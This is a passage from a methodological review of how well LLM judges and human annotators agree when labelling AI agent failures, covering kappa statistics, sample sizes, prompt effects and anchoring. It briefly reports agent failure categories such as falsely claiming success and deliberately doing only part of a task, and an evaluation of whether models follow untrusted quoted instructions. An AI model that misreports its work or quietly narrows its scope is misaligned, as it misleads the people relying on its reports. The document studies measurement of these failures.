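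The final judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a pooled kappa of 0.51. This was measured on the same 182 failures that guided the 14 rounds of tuning, so agreement on new failures is probably lower. In the six categories where the judge's kappa reached 0.5, its mean was 0.61, compared with 0.71 between the human panels. Shi and colleagues describe these two figures as essentially equal, but they picked the six categories because the judge scored well on them in this sample, so the 0.61 is also somewhat optimistic.

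They combined the other six categories into "Others" and ran the judge on 5,898 failures. (The main text gives slightly different counts from the appendix on the procedure, with 200 failures labeled by people and 6,028 by the judge.) "Others" includes False Success Claim and Unverified Claim, so the chart doesn't show how often models wrongly report success. The judge had assigned Unverified Claim about a tenth as often as it appeared in the reference labels.

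Combining the weak categories is more honest than charting them separately, but it hides a lot. When Opus 4.6 ran in Terminus-2, agent software that works with any company's models, "Others" was the largest category at 24.3%. The shares for each combination of model and software add up to only 79% to 86%. At least 14% to 21% of failures, depending on the combination, must therefore have received no label, and the share is higher if some failures counted in several categories.

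### MAST and its small samples

Harbor-Index follows steps from an earlier study of a different kind of system. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes for systems in which several agents work together. Annotators read more than 150 transcripts from five such systems and recorded the failures they noticed until they stopped finding new kinds. This took each annotator over 20 hours.

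Three annotators then tested the draft taxonomy in rounds, using five different transcripts each time. In the first round, their kappa was 0.24. They discussed the disagreements, then split, merged and redefined failure modes until they agreed on all five transcripts. Kappa was 0.92 in the second round and 0.84 in the third.

The paper's headline figure is a kappa of 0.88 on 15 transcripts. But 0.88 is the mean of only the second and third rounds, so it seems to rest on ten transcripts. The mean of all three rounds is 0.67. Using new transcripts in each round was still a strength, because definitions that suited only the first five would have failed on the next five. Without changing the taxonomy further, the annotators also reached a kappa of 0.79 on two systems that were not used to develop it.

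There is less evidence for the judge's labels. Cemri and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on the five transcripts from the third round. Its kappa was 0.58 when it had only the definitions and 0.77 when it also had examples of the failure modes. Five transcripts and 14 failure modes make 70 yes-or-no decisions, and most of the answers are no. The reported precision and recall are consistent with about 10 failures marked correctly, 2 marked wrongly and 3 missed, so a few different answers could have changed the 0.77 substantially.

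MAST's labels are not exclusive either. The judge marks each failure mode as present or absent, and the published percentages are shares of all the "present" marks, as in UniACE. Step repetition is the most common failure mode, at 17%. Some modes with similar symptoms often appear together (correlations reach 0.63). Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated judge may confuse them, and an overall kappa can't show whether it does.

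### Five more comparisons

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) studied agents that carry out whole research projects, from idea to written report. Three experts labeled 50 transcripts using a taxonomy that grew to 45 failure patterns. They refined the taxonomy over five rounds and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the last round. On the same 50 transcripts, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.75 for individual patterns and 0.83 for the four root causes that group them. Agreement tends to rise when categories are broader, because confusing two patterns within a group no longer counts as a disagreement.

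A simpler judge that read only the transcript, in a single call, reached 0.53 and 0.62. The better judge could also open the agent's code and data files, so it could notice when a report claimed a result that the code had never produced. It also had a structured rubric and a program that rejected weak analyses, so file access may not explain the whole difference. Fei and colleagues found that failures with concrete traces were easier to agree on than failures of self-monitoring, so they treat one group of patterns as less certain. This uncertainty affects their main conclusion that agents lack the ability to check and revise their own work.

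Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) made the strictest human comparison in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They divided accounts of failures from research papers and GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, into fragments that each described one fault. They then assigned each fragment one of 65 failure types. Dividing the accounts first avoids much of the difficulty of giving one label to a failure with several faults. Agreement in a pilot was only 0.3 to 0.4, so they revised the instructions. A second annotator, who had trained on separate examples and could not see the earlier labels, then reached agreement of 0.65 on 150 GitHub failures and 0.72 on 80 from the literature.

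*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports raw agreement instead of kappa. The benchmark scores agents on everyday jobs such as planning a trip. To find out why agents lost points, the researchers read 100 deductions and sorted them into types. They then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 sort the same deductions, and it agreed with them on 92. From the shares they report for each type, chance agreement would be about one in eight, which puts kappa near 0.91. The weakness is that the researchers tested the judge on the same 100 deductions they had used to derive the types.

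Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave each of two agents half of a puzzle and checked whether their conversation went through four stages. The agents should make only claims they can trace to a source (grounding), ask each other for missing facts (querying), combine their information (integration) and recompute the answer before accepting it (re-derivation). Four experts labeled 100 conversations without seeing the scores or the judge's answers.

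| Study | People with people | Judge with people | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.51 | 182 failures, also used to tune the judge |
| Cemri and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.77 | 10 or 15 transcripts for people, 5 for the judge |
| Fei and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.75 | 50 transcripts, after five rounds of refinement |
| Li, Bahsoon and Chen | 0.65 and 0.72 | 0.81 and 0.72 | 150 GitHub and 80 literature failures for people, the full collection for the model |
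| Huang and colleagues | not reported | 92% raw agreement | 100 deductions, also used to derive the types |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.73 | 100 conversations, half of them failures |

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, is the most cautious about using such labels. Xia assigned failure types by written rules and had people check a sample blind. Xia uses the labels only to describe overall patterns, not as the established cause of any single failure. The published files include the annotators' labels and confusion matrices, so researchers can see which categories the rules and the people confused.

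### Comparing a judge with a majority vote

In the study by Sun and colleagues, the judge agreed with the experts' majority vote more than the experts agreed with each other on three of the four stages. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so anyone competent should agree with it more than with a single expert. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert.

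A fairer test would compare each expert with the majority of the other three. The paper doesn't give that figure, but a simple model can estimate it. Suppose the right answer to each question is yes half of the time, and each expert independently gives the right answer with the same probability a. The kappa between two experts is then (2a − 1)². For grounding, a kappa of 0.398 means a is about 0.82. The majority of three such experts is right 91% of the time, and a fourth expert's kappa with that majority would be about 0.52.

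| Stage | Experts with each other | Judge with majority | One expert with majority of the others (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Querying | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Integration | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Re-derivation | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

This estimate suggests that the judge did better than a typical expert on grounding but somewhat worse on the other three stages. For grounding, the experts had to find every invented detail in a long conversation, and they differed in how strict they were. The estimate is crude, since experts probably make some of the same mistakes and the true answers were not evenly split.

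Agreement also depended on which experts were compared. On re-derivation, one pair had a kappa of 0.70 and another had 0.37. A study with only two annotators could have reported either value.

### Why kappa falls when one category dominates

The earlier example of a rare category had high raw agreement but a low kappa. A formula gives the size of this effect for raters of any quality. Let π be the share of failures that truly have a certain fault. Let s be the probability that a rater marks a failure that has it, and f the probability that the rater marks one that doesn't. Each rater then says yes on a share q = sπ + f(1 − π) of the failures. If two equally good raters make their mistakes independently,

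κ = (s − f)² π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))

The table uses raters who are right 90% of the time, so s = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Failures with the fault | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of a rater's marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 90% |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 69% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 50% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 32% |
| 2% | 82% | 0.12 | 16% |

The raters make mistakes at the same rate in every row. Kappa falls because the true labels vary less from one failure to the next as the category gets rarer, so mistakes account for more of the variation in the raters' answers, and eventually for most of it. Kappa also falls when a category is very common. With these raters, a category that covers 90% of failures has the same kappa as one that covers 10%.

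The low kappa reflects a real problem for anyone reading a failure chart, even though raw agreement never changes. As the last column shows, when a fault occurs in 5% of failures, two thirds of the marks for it are wrong.

This dependence makes fixed thresholds hard to interpret. With Harbor-Index's cutoff of 0.5, these raters would meet it for a category found in 20% of failures but miss it for one found in 10%. One of the categories that Shi and colleagues moved into "Others" had only two positive cases in the reference labels, too few to tell whether the judge can recognize it.

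Pooling all the categories into one kappa can create the opposite problem by making raters look better than they are. Two raters who never read a transcript could each mark category A on a random half of the failures and category B on a random 2%. Their kappa within each category would be 0. With the decisions pooled, however, they would agree 73% of the time against 62% expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.30. They would get credit just for knowing that A is common and B is rare. A good pooled kappa can therefore hide categories that nobody can label, and readers can't identify those categories if a study reports only the pooled figure.

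### How many failures a kappa needs

Fifty failures are not many. For a sample of n, the standard error of kappa is roughly

SE = √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is again the observed agreement and p_e the chance agreement. Suppose that a judge and a person agree on 40 of 50 failures and that chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is 0.60 and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) / 0.5 = 0.11. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from 0.38 to 0.82. The judge could be mediocre or very good.

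With 182 failures the interval would run from 0.48 to 0.72. Narrowing it to 0.1 on either side would take about 250 failures.

Kappa is less precise for a single category. Suppose the judge and the person both mark a category on 3 of the 50 failures, and each also marks it on 2 that the other doesn't. Kappa is then 0.56, and the formula gives an interval from 0.14 to 0.97, though with so few cases this interval is only a rough guide. If the person had agreed with one more of the judge's marks, kappa would have been 0.69.

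Asking many questions about each transcript helps less than it seems to, because the answers are not independent. A rater who checks 50 transcripts for 45 failure patterns makes 2,250 decisions, but misunderstanding one transcript may make several of its 45 answers wrong. A confidence interval that treats all 2,250 decisions as independent will be too narrow, so it is safer to base the interval on the number of transcripts.

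### When the agreement is not independent

Even with a large sample, a high kappa can partly reflect how the annotators worked together. In the studies that report early rounds, agreement started low, at 0.24 for MAST and 0.3 to 0.4 for the GitHub and literature failures. Discussion then improved the written definitions, but it also gave the annotators shared habits that they may never have written down. A judge, or another team that downloads the taxonomy, receives only the written definitions.

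Annotators who relabel transcripts they have already discussed may simply remember what they decided, which would raise their agreement. Cemri and colleagues avoided this by using new transcripts after each discussion. Fei and colleagues describe one sample of 50 for all five of their rounds, so memory may have raised their 0.85.

The people who label the sample often also wrote the categories. Huang and colleagues derived their types from the same 100 deductions they labeled, and MAST's three annotators rewrote its definitions between rounds. Such people already know what each category is supposed to mean, so their labels are a poor test of whether someone else could apply it. The second annotator in the GitHub study provides a better test. The kappas there, 0.65 and 0.72, are lower than those for MAST and AutoResearch, but the task was also harder in some ways because there were 65 types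 to choose from.

Seeing a model's answer first can also pull people's labels toward the model's, an effect called anchoring. In the GitHub study, a human annotator chose the labels after software that included a language model proposed candidates. The annotator's labels agreed with those of DeepSeek-V3.1 at a kappa of 0.81, well above the 0.65 between the two human annotators. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but the first annotator and the model may also just have applied the instructions more similarly than the second annotator did. Li, Bahsoon and Chen treat the agreement with the model only as supporting evidence and rely on the blind comparison between the human annotators.

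Anchoring can be harder to spot when everyone works from the same summary. In EverydayBench, a GPT-5.4 judge wrote a short reason for each lost point, and the researchers used these reasons to sort the deductions into types. If GPT-5.4's reason was wrong, the people and the second judge could easily have chosen the same type because they relied on the same error. For AutoResearch, a language model also helped to decide whether the judge's findings matched the experts' at the level of individual patterns, so the 0.75 is not based on human judgment alone.

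Some studies rely on agreement measured in other studies. The 2024 paper on SWE-agent, an agent that fixes software bugs, reported 87% agreement between its judge's failure labels and human ones. A later study cited this figure in support of its own labels, although its judge, models and data were different. Much smaller changes can alter agreement considerably. Adding examples to the prompt raised o1's kappa on the MAST transcripts from 0.58 to 0.77, and rewriting one definition in Harbor-Index lowered a category's kappa from 0.48 to 0. The 87% is evidence about the judge, prompt and transcripts that produced it, so a new study needs its own human-labeled sample.

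People and judges can agree and all be wrong. Reviewers of the hardest candidate tasks for Harbor-Index rejected about a third as broken. In several tasks the official answer was wrong, and all 16 combinations of model and software had independently reached the same correct answer. To apply the label Wrong Factual Answer, a rater must quote the agent's answer and the answer the verifier expected. On a task with a wrong official answer, two annotators and a judge could all follow the instructions, agree, and blame the agent for an error in the benchmark.

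The original list had a category for some of these cases, Specification–Verification Mismatch, which covered reasonable answers that the verifier rejects because of a requirement missing from the instructions. The second panel used it much more than the first, so its kappa was low and the researchers dropped it. They concluded that the second panel had overused it, but that panel may have been closer to the truth, since so many of the hardest tasks were broken. Kappa can't show which panel was right. Without the category, the judge could only leave such failures unlabeled or attribute them to something else.

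## Labelling the same failures again under changed conditions

Kappa between a judge model and a person may be low because the category is too vague for anyone to apply, the model is too weak, or its prompt differs from the instructions the person received. Kappa alone doesn't show which, so researchers can have the same failures labeled again after changing one thing, such as the order of the categories, the rater, the prompt, or what the rater can see.

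### A result that depended on which test came first

The most extensive set of these experiments began as an ordinary failure analysis. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, wanted to know how often models notice part of a maths problem and then lose track of it. Twelve models answered 22 school-level word problems, each in nine of eleven languages. The problems come from only eight templates, with different numbers filled in. After removing runs where the software had failed, Beesetty had 2,316 answers, of which 1,546 were wrong.

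The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received the question, the correct answer and the model's full response. It decided whether the response was right and looked for three kinds of failure:

- *Compositional Collapse*: the model notices a required part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and later drops it or misapplies it as a whole.
- *Reasoning Drift*: the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that spreads through the rest.
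- *Format Instability*: the response breaks a required output structure. This applied to only one group of problems.

For each kind of failure, the judge had to quote a passage as evidence or write "none", so it could find evidence for several kinds in the same failure. A program then chose one label by checking for Collapse first and stopping at the first match. Failures with no quoted evidence went into a residual category, Mismodeling. Under this procedure, Collapse was the most common category in all twelve models.

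Of the 1,546 failures, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and in 761 of those the categories were Collapse and Drift. The two definitions seem to overlap. A model that notes a discount, calculates correctly for three lines and then forgets the discount has dropped a required part and has also made a late error after correct early steps.

When Beesetty tested for Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common category in eleven of the twelve models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which had overlapping evidence in only 10.9% of its failures, compared with at least 30.5% for every other model. Its failures may have been easier to separate, or Sonnet 5, which was also the judge, may have judged its own failures differently.

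The position of the residual category makes no difference, so only the six possible orders of the other three categories matter. Across these orders, Collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% and Drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. Collapse was the most common category in three of the orders and Drift in the other three. Collapse's highest share is the percentage of failures with any evidence of Collapse, and its lowest is the percentage with evidence of Collapse alone.

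The order can also reverse a comparison between two models. With Collapse first, it accounts for 90.2% of the failures of Neural-Chat-7b, the weakest model, and 62.5% of Sonnet 5's. With Drift first, Collapse's share is still 51.6% for Sonnet 5 but falls to about 18% for Neural-Chat, because 72.3% of Neural-Chat's failures had overlapping evidence. Overlap was most common among the four of the twelve models that solved fewer than 10% of the problems. It was still 38.7% among the other eight, so the problem isn't confined to models that can barely do the task.

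The results for Prejzner's small Polish models depended on order in the same way, but a program assigned the overlapping tags there, whereas here a language model assigned them after reading the responses. Beesetty withdrew the claim about the most common category and reported the share of failures with any Collapse evidence. That share doesn't depend on the order, though its accuracy depends on whether the judge identified the evidence correctly.

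### Ruling out explanations one at a time

To check the evidence, Beesetty had native speakers, one for each of the eleven languages, review 179 responses. They saw the question, the correct answer and the response, but not the judge's findings or the name of the category. They first decided whether the final answer was correct. If it was wrong, they also decided whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

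The reviewers and the judge agreed on correctness for 97.8% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.932. All four disagreements involved text that had been cut off. Unreadable responses or careless reviewers would have lowered this agreement too, so neither can explain the result on the second question. For the 142 responses that the reviewers considered wrong, the answers compare as follows.

| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse | Total |
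|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: Collapse** | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| **Judge: not Collapse** | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| **Total** | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 72 responses (50.7%), compared with 45.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.093. Kappa can be misleading when raters use a label at very different rates, and the judge used this label much more often than the reviewers did, but the raw agreement is also poor.

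Either nobody can apply the category consistently, or the judge applies it differently from people. Labels from one person per response can't show which is true, so Beesetty recruited a second native speaker of each language to label the same 142 responses without seeing the first labels. The second group marked 21 responses as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups had a kappa of 0.659, while the judge's kappa with each group was below 0.1. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently. Counting every "unclear" as a yes, which lowers the two groups' agreement the most, still gives a kappa of 0.467.

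Beesetty next kept the judge's prompt and changed the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the reviewers no better than Claude had. Qwen2.5-32b did worse and erred in the opposite direction, finding Collapse in 13.2% of the responses, compared with about 41% for the reviewers. Taken alone, these results would suggest that current models can't make this judgment.

The last step showed that at least one of them can. Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' exact instructions and had it relabel the same responses.

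| Raters compared | Kappa | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| First and second reviewers | 0.659 | 121 |
| Claude with its original prompt, and second reviewers | 0.094 | 121 |
| DeepSeek with the original prompt, and second reviewers | 0.090 | 121 |
| DeepSeek and Claude, both with the original prompt | 0.333 | 121 |
| Claude with the reviewers' instructions, and first reviewers | 0.537 | 106 |
| Claude with the reviewers' instructions, and second reviewers | 0.636 | 106 |
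| Claude with the reviewers' instructions, and its own original labels | 0.197 | 106 |

Claude now agreed with the second reviewers almost as well as the first reviewers had, and much better than it agreed with itself under the original prompt. It also stopped finding too many Collapses. The comparison is slightly biased in Claude's favour, because the last three rows leave out 15 responses that Claude called unclear, and people might also agree more on the 106 that remain. But on those same 106 responses, Claude's agreement with the second reviewers under the original prompt was only 0.147, so leaving out the unclear responses does not explain the improvement.

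The two sets of instructions differed in four ways:

- The original prompt counted parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", and the reviewers' definition covered only parts it had noticed.
- The original prompt asked for evidence of every failure mode in every response, which encourages a judge to find something. The reviewers answered one yes-or-no question, and only about wrong answers.
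- The reviewers received a worked example.
- The original prompt told the judge to assess the response against the correct answer.

The experiment changed all four together, so it can't show which mattered. The Harbor-Index team found that separate yes-or-no questions lowered their judge's agreement with people, so the form of the question alone is an unlikely explanation. The worked example may have taught people and the judge the same narrow reading of the category. In that case, 0.659 applies only to this definition with this example, and another example might produce a different set of consistent labels. The experiment showed that the original labels were not reproducible, but it did not prove that the reviewers' labels were correct, because no one had an independent record of what the models had done wrong.

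### A missing clause that looked like a reasoning failure

Over the whole sample, the judge found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did, in 66.2% of the wrong responses against 36.6%. Beesetty split the figures by language and then by problem, and found that much of the excess came from one group of two problems, where the ratio was 4.18, compared with 1.17 everywhere else. Without this split, the excess could have looked like a general bias in the judge.

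In these problems, Ibrahim's dogs each have 13 puppies "with spots", for a total of 702. The correct answer is 89%, because 801 of the 900 puppies are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so a careful reader counts only the other 99 spotted puppies and answers 11%.

The Bengali responses reached that answer. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages. The judge was given 89% as the correct answer, and it labeled 27 of the 32 sampled responses as Collapse, as if the models had noticed Ibrahim's puppies and then lost track of them. The two groups of reviewers were also given 89%, but they chose Collapse for only 4 and 8 of the responses. One reviewer wrote, without being asked about the translation, that the model had left the puppies out "because spots were not mentioned".

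Beesetty had already run an automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation. It caught a Chinese problem in which a missing quantity changed the answer from 40 empty apartments to 500, but it couldn't catch the error in the puppy problem, because all the numbers were still there. Someone had to read that problem to find the error, and it stood out for review because the judge and the reviewers had disagreed.

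The defect explains much of the judge's excess but not the low agreement. With both problems removed, kappa between the judge and the first reviewers is still only 0.180. Sampling only the first six languages to come back from review would have hidden the gap, because the rates of Collapse in those languages were almost equal, at 62.1% for the judge and 58.6% for the reviewers. Beesetty notes that the models did best in these languages.

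It is unclear how far these results generalise, because Beesetty studied one category, which he had defined himself, on eight templates of school mathematics. Each round had only one reviewer per language, so a reviewer's strictness can't be separated from an effect of the language. Beesetty himself was the Telugu reviewer in the first round. The sample was also balanced on the judge's labels, so 66.2% does not estimate how often the judge finds Collapse in general. He did not test whether the models would rank differently under the reviewers' labels. Two raters can disagree about individual failures and still reach similar totals, as the judge (56.5%) and the reviewers (48.2%) nearly did outside the two problems.

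### Changing the judge

Under the same prompt, Claude and DeepSeek disagreed about Collapse on three responses in ten. In a larger comparison, disagreements were spread unevenly across the categories. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) studied whether storing a model at lower precision changes how it reasons. Llama-3.3-70B labeled 30,000 responses. It sorted correct answers into No Failure and Hollow Convergence, where the reasoning is incomplete or can't be checked, and wrong answers into four kinds of failure. A second judge pass then labeled 600 responses independently.

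| Category | Responses | Same label from both judges |
|---|---|---|
| No Failure | 227 | 90.3% |
| Hollow Convergence | 73 | 82.2% |
| Shortcut Collapse (skips required steps) | 155 | 80.6% |
| Premise Hijacking (reasons from a false assumption) | 85 | 38.8% |
| Overcounting (continues past the right answer) | 13 | 7.7% |
| Confidence Snowballing (one early error spreads) | 36 | 0% |

Overall agreement was 71.3%. Adding up the rows gives about 88% agreement for the correct answers and 55% for the wrong ones. Only the 55% figure concerns failure categories in the usual sense.

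Two people had labeled a separate set of 300 responses and reached a kappa of 0.906. All 21 of their disagreements were between No Failure and Hollow Convergence, so they agreed perfectly on the four kinds of wrong answer, including the one on which the judges never agreed. Oladri and colleagues expected the judges to struggle where a category depends on noticing something subtle, such as a single early mistake. The published examples suggest another possible problem, because two answers presented as wrong are correct as printed. In the example for Shortcut Collapse, a car travels at 60 mph for 2.5 hours and the model answers 150 miles. In the one for Confidence Snowballing, Sam has 12 marbles, John has three times as many, and the model gives a total of 48. Whatever the cause, the judges that produced the 30,000 labels agreed less than the two people did.

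The uneven agreement affects the main finding about failures. When the smallest model went from full precision to 4 bits, Shortcut Collapse rose from 44% to 78% of its wrong answers, and Confidence Snowballing fell from 15.8% to almost nothing. Oladri and colleagues treat the rise as solid and the fall as only suggestive. However, each response has only one label, so mislabelling in one category also changes another category's share. If every Snowballing label at full precision should have been Shortcut Collapse, the true rise would be from about 60% to 78%, roughly half as large. Errors in Premise Hijacking labels could change it further.

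Judges agree more when the label describes an event in the transcript. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 1,000 tasks, 750 of which required a tool. In those 750 tasks, the tool returned a made-up value that contradicted what a model would probably remember, so a remembered value in the answer suggested that the model had ignored the tool. A fixed program and two judge models with different prompts each labeled every response. The program marked a result as ignored if the returned value was missing from the answer.

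Kappa was 0.773 between the two judges and about 0.65 between each judge and the program. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.693 for all three. The raters labeled successes as well as failures, so these figures partly reflect the easier task of telling the two apart. By type of failure, kappa was 0.78 for skipping a needed tool, 0.60 for inventing information and 0.53 for ignoring the tool's result.

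Kappa was only 0.23 for calling a tool unnecessarily, although raw agreement was 95%. Soni attributes the low kappa to the label's rarity, which does lower kappa. But a program could determine whether a call was unnecessary by checking the log, as with the timeouts in Harbor-Index.

In 8.4% of cases, both judges overruled the program. Soni attributes this to the judges recognising correct answers that paraphrased the tool's value, which a program searching for an exact string would miss. This is plausible, but Soni also warns that the judges may share blind spots, which could produce the same agreement against the program. One judge was also stricter, finding about six percentage points fewer clean uses of tools than the other, so a model's measured failure rate would depend noticeably on which judge an evaluator chose.

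### Changing what the judge sees

In the puppy problem, the judge went wrong partly because it relied on the correct answer it was given. Withholding the answer can also cause errors, since a judge may need it to recognise what went wrong. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, tested this on a small scale with 18 items that check whether a model can tell a real instruction from one that is quoted or comes from an untrusted source. Three small models answered the items, and Reynolds labelled the 54 responses and recorded what each failure should be attributed to. Three judges then labelled the responses twice, once with a description of the expected behaviour and once without.

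| Judge | Agreement on attribution, expected behaviour visible | Expected behaviour withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77.8% | 68.5% |
| Always answering "none" | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Without the description, no judge did much better than a rule that never attributes a failure to anything. This evidence is weak because there were only 18 different items. On a related label, whether the response complied with a policy, one judge's agreement dropped by 16.7 points. Reynolds pooled the three judges to allow for chance and estimates that judge's true drop at 9.7 points, with an interval from a gain of about 2 points to a drop of 26.

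Higher agreement with the description visible may not mean better judgment either. Reynolds wrote both the descriptions and the reference labels, so a description also gives the judge information about how Reynolds thinks about the item. In one item, "the previous instruction" could refer to either of two instructions, and the expected behaviour was to ask which. All three models picked one. Reynolds labeled all three responses capability failures and now considers that label the weakest in the study, but two of the three still count as agreements for the first judge.

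Other evaluators don't tell the judge model whether the agent succeeded. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 coding agents on 100 large software changes, and the best agents completed 14. Rules detect most failure modes from the logs, for example by comparing the files an agent edited with those in the reference solution. A judge model handles six modes that require interpretation, such as misreading the requirement or adopting a plan that can't work. The judge is given the task and the agent's visible steps, but not the reference solution or the outcome, and it must cite the steps that support its label.

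The outcome is hidden from the judge because almost any plan looks flawed to someone who knows it failed. A judge that isn't shown the outcome has to find the flaw in the plan itself. Hiding the outcome also keeps a wrong reference answer, like the one in the puppy problem, from misleading the judge. But the judge may miss errors that are visible only in light of the result. To measure this tradeoff, an evaluator could have the same judge label the same failures with and without the outcome.

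Even when the outcome is hidden from the judge, the prompt can still contain hints. The prompt used by Peng and colleagues can include a list of statements in which the agent seems to reduce the scope of its work. The judge is instructed that deliberately doing only part of the task is usually a flawed plan, and that it may answer "none" for such a statement only if the agent later completed the rest. Flawed plans then made up nearly all the planning failures, and misjudged scope was the most common failure of understanding, or tied for most common, for 27 of the 28 agents. Both findings may be true of the agents, but the prompt also directed the judge to look for these failures.

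In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly hints can affect judges that are able to check the facts by running code, querying databases and inspecting the agent's files. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 138 failed attempts and marked each of seven or nine failure categories as present or absent. The researchers then added one sentence to its prompt, stating that someone had already tagged the attempt with the categories on the list.

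They measured the effect as the share of the remaining categories that the judge also marked when given the note. For example, a judge that marked 2 of 7 categories without the note and 6 with it would have added 4 of the remaining 5, or 80%. The average effect was almost exactly 80% when the note credited a domain expert.

| Note added to the prompt | Remaining categories now marked |
|---|---|
| Tagged by a domain expert | 79.8% |
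| Tagged by an automated checker | 53.5% |
| Previously identified by a judge model | 38.1% |
| "Possibly" showing the categories, per an automated checker | 21.9% |
| Categories flagged by an expert, with an instruction to verify them | 21.6% |

These figures measure how much the labels changed, not how many became wrong, because no one knew which categories truly applied. But most failed attempts probably did not have nearly every fault on the list. An evaluator who shows a second judge the first judge's labels and asks for confirmation is giving it the third kind of note in the table, and some of the resulting agreement will probably come from that note.

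Brown and colleagues tested four judges on plain verdicts of success or failure, where the right answer was known, by adding a note that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. Over five sets of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed about 11% of its correct verdicts after seeing the note. Claude Opus 4.7, which had been the most accurate of the four without the note, reversed 38%. The worst case was Qwen3-235B on database tasks, which reversed 36 of 47 correct verdicts. In one example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, but still failed the attempt because of the expert's reported verdict.

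In a test with Sonnet 4.6, an instruction to disregard earlier reviews reduced the harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the cases where a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. If the purpose of labelling failures again is an independent check, leaving earlier opinions out of the prompt avoids this trade-off.

### Running the same judge again

Even with an identical prompt, a judge can give different answers on different runs. Brown and colleagues ran each condition three times and took the majority verdict. In one task, an agent had to find five East Asian string instruments in a museum's collection, and it called an erhu a "huqin", the name of the family the erhu belongs to. The reference verdict was success. Without a note, the judge accepted the answer in two runs and rejected it in one. With a false note that the work was incomplete, it rejected the answer in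 all three, which made its verdicts more consistent but less accurate.

Brown and colleagues kept the three runs separate when they classified why the verdicts had changed, because the same judge could go wrong on the same task for different reasons. A majority vote hides this variation. Suppose a judge labels a failure Local-Only in 70% of runs and Near-Miss in 30%. Two runs will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the majority of three runs will be Local-Only 78% of the time. The vote makes the label more repeatable, but the failure is still borderline, and the split between runs helps show this. Storing each run's label costs nothing extra once the runs have been paid for.

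Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most likely next word, makes repeated runs more alike. But a small change in the prompt, such as listing the categories in a different order, could still change the label of a borderline case. Beesetty's six orders don't test this, because the program applied them after the judge had finished. Soni had one judge work through the possible labels in sequence and the other gather evidence before choosing, but the judges were also different models, so their disagreements can't be attributed to the prompts. A direct test would be to shuffle the categories in the prompt and label the same failures again with the same model. If the labels change more than they do between two runs of the same prompt, the order is affecting them.

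Stable labels can still be wrong. Suppose two judges each mislabel 20% of failures in a taxonomy with two equally common categories. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of the failures, for a kappa of 0.36. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on everything and kappa will be 1. Their accuracy is 80% in both cases. In Beesetty's results, which show a milder version of this, DeepSeek agreed with Claude's original labels considerably better than either model agreed with the reviewers. If a second model had been the only check, the labels would have looked imperfect but usable, with no sign of a problem with the prompt or the missing spots.

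## Tests against failures whose cause is known

Beesetty had no independent record of what the models had done wrong, so his experiments could only compare labels with other labels. Three methods get closer to the true cause. Experts can study each failed run and mark the mistake that decided the outcome. Researchers can insert a fault into a run that would otherwise have succeeded, so they know its place and type. They can also correct the step that a judge blames, let the agent continue from there and see whether it succeeds.

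Most of these tests measure whether a judge can find the step that went wrong, and fewer measure whether it can identify the kind of mistake. Finding the step still matters for a failure chart, because a judge that picks the wrong step will often describe the wrong mistake.

### What experts mark as the cause

Who&When, a dataset from 2025, set the pattern for this kind of test. It contains 184 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, and experts marked the *decisive error* in each one. *CORRECT* (2025) writes out the definition. Let R be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let τ[k] be the run τ with a correct step in place of step k. The set of decisive errors is

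D = {k : R(τ) = 0 and R(τ[k]) = 1}

and the label goes to the earliest step in D. This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. In the invented warehouse example, where two errors each spoiled the averages, D is empty and there is no decisive error at all. Annotators who only read a transcript also have to imagine how the corrected run would have gone.

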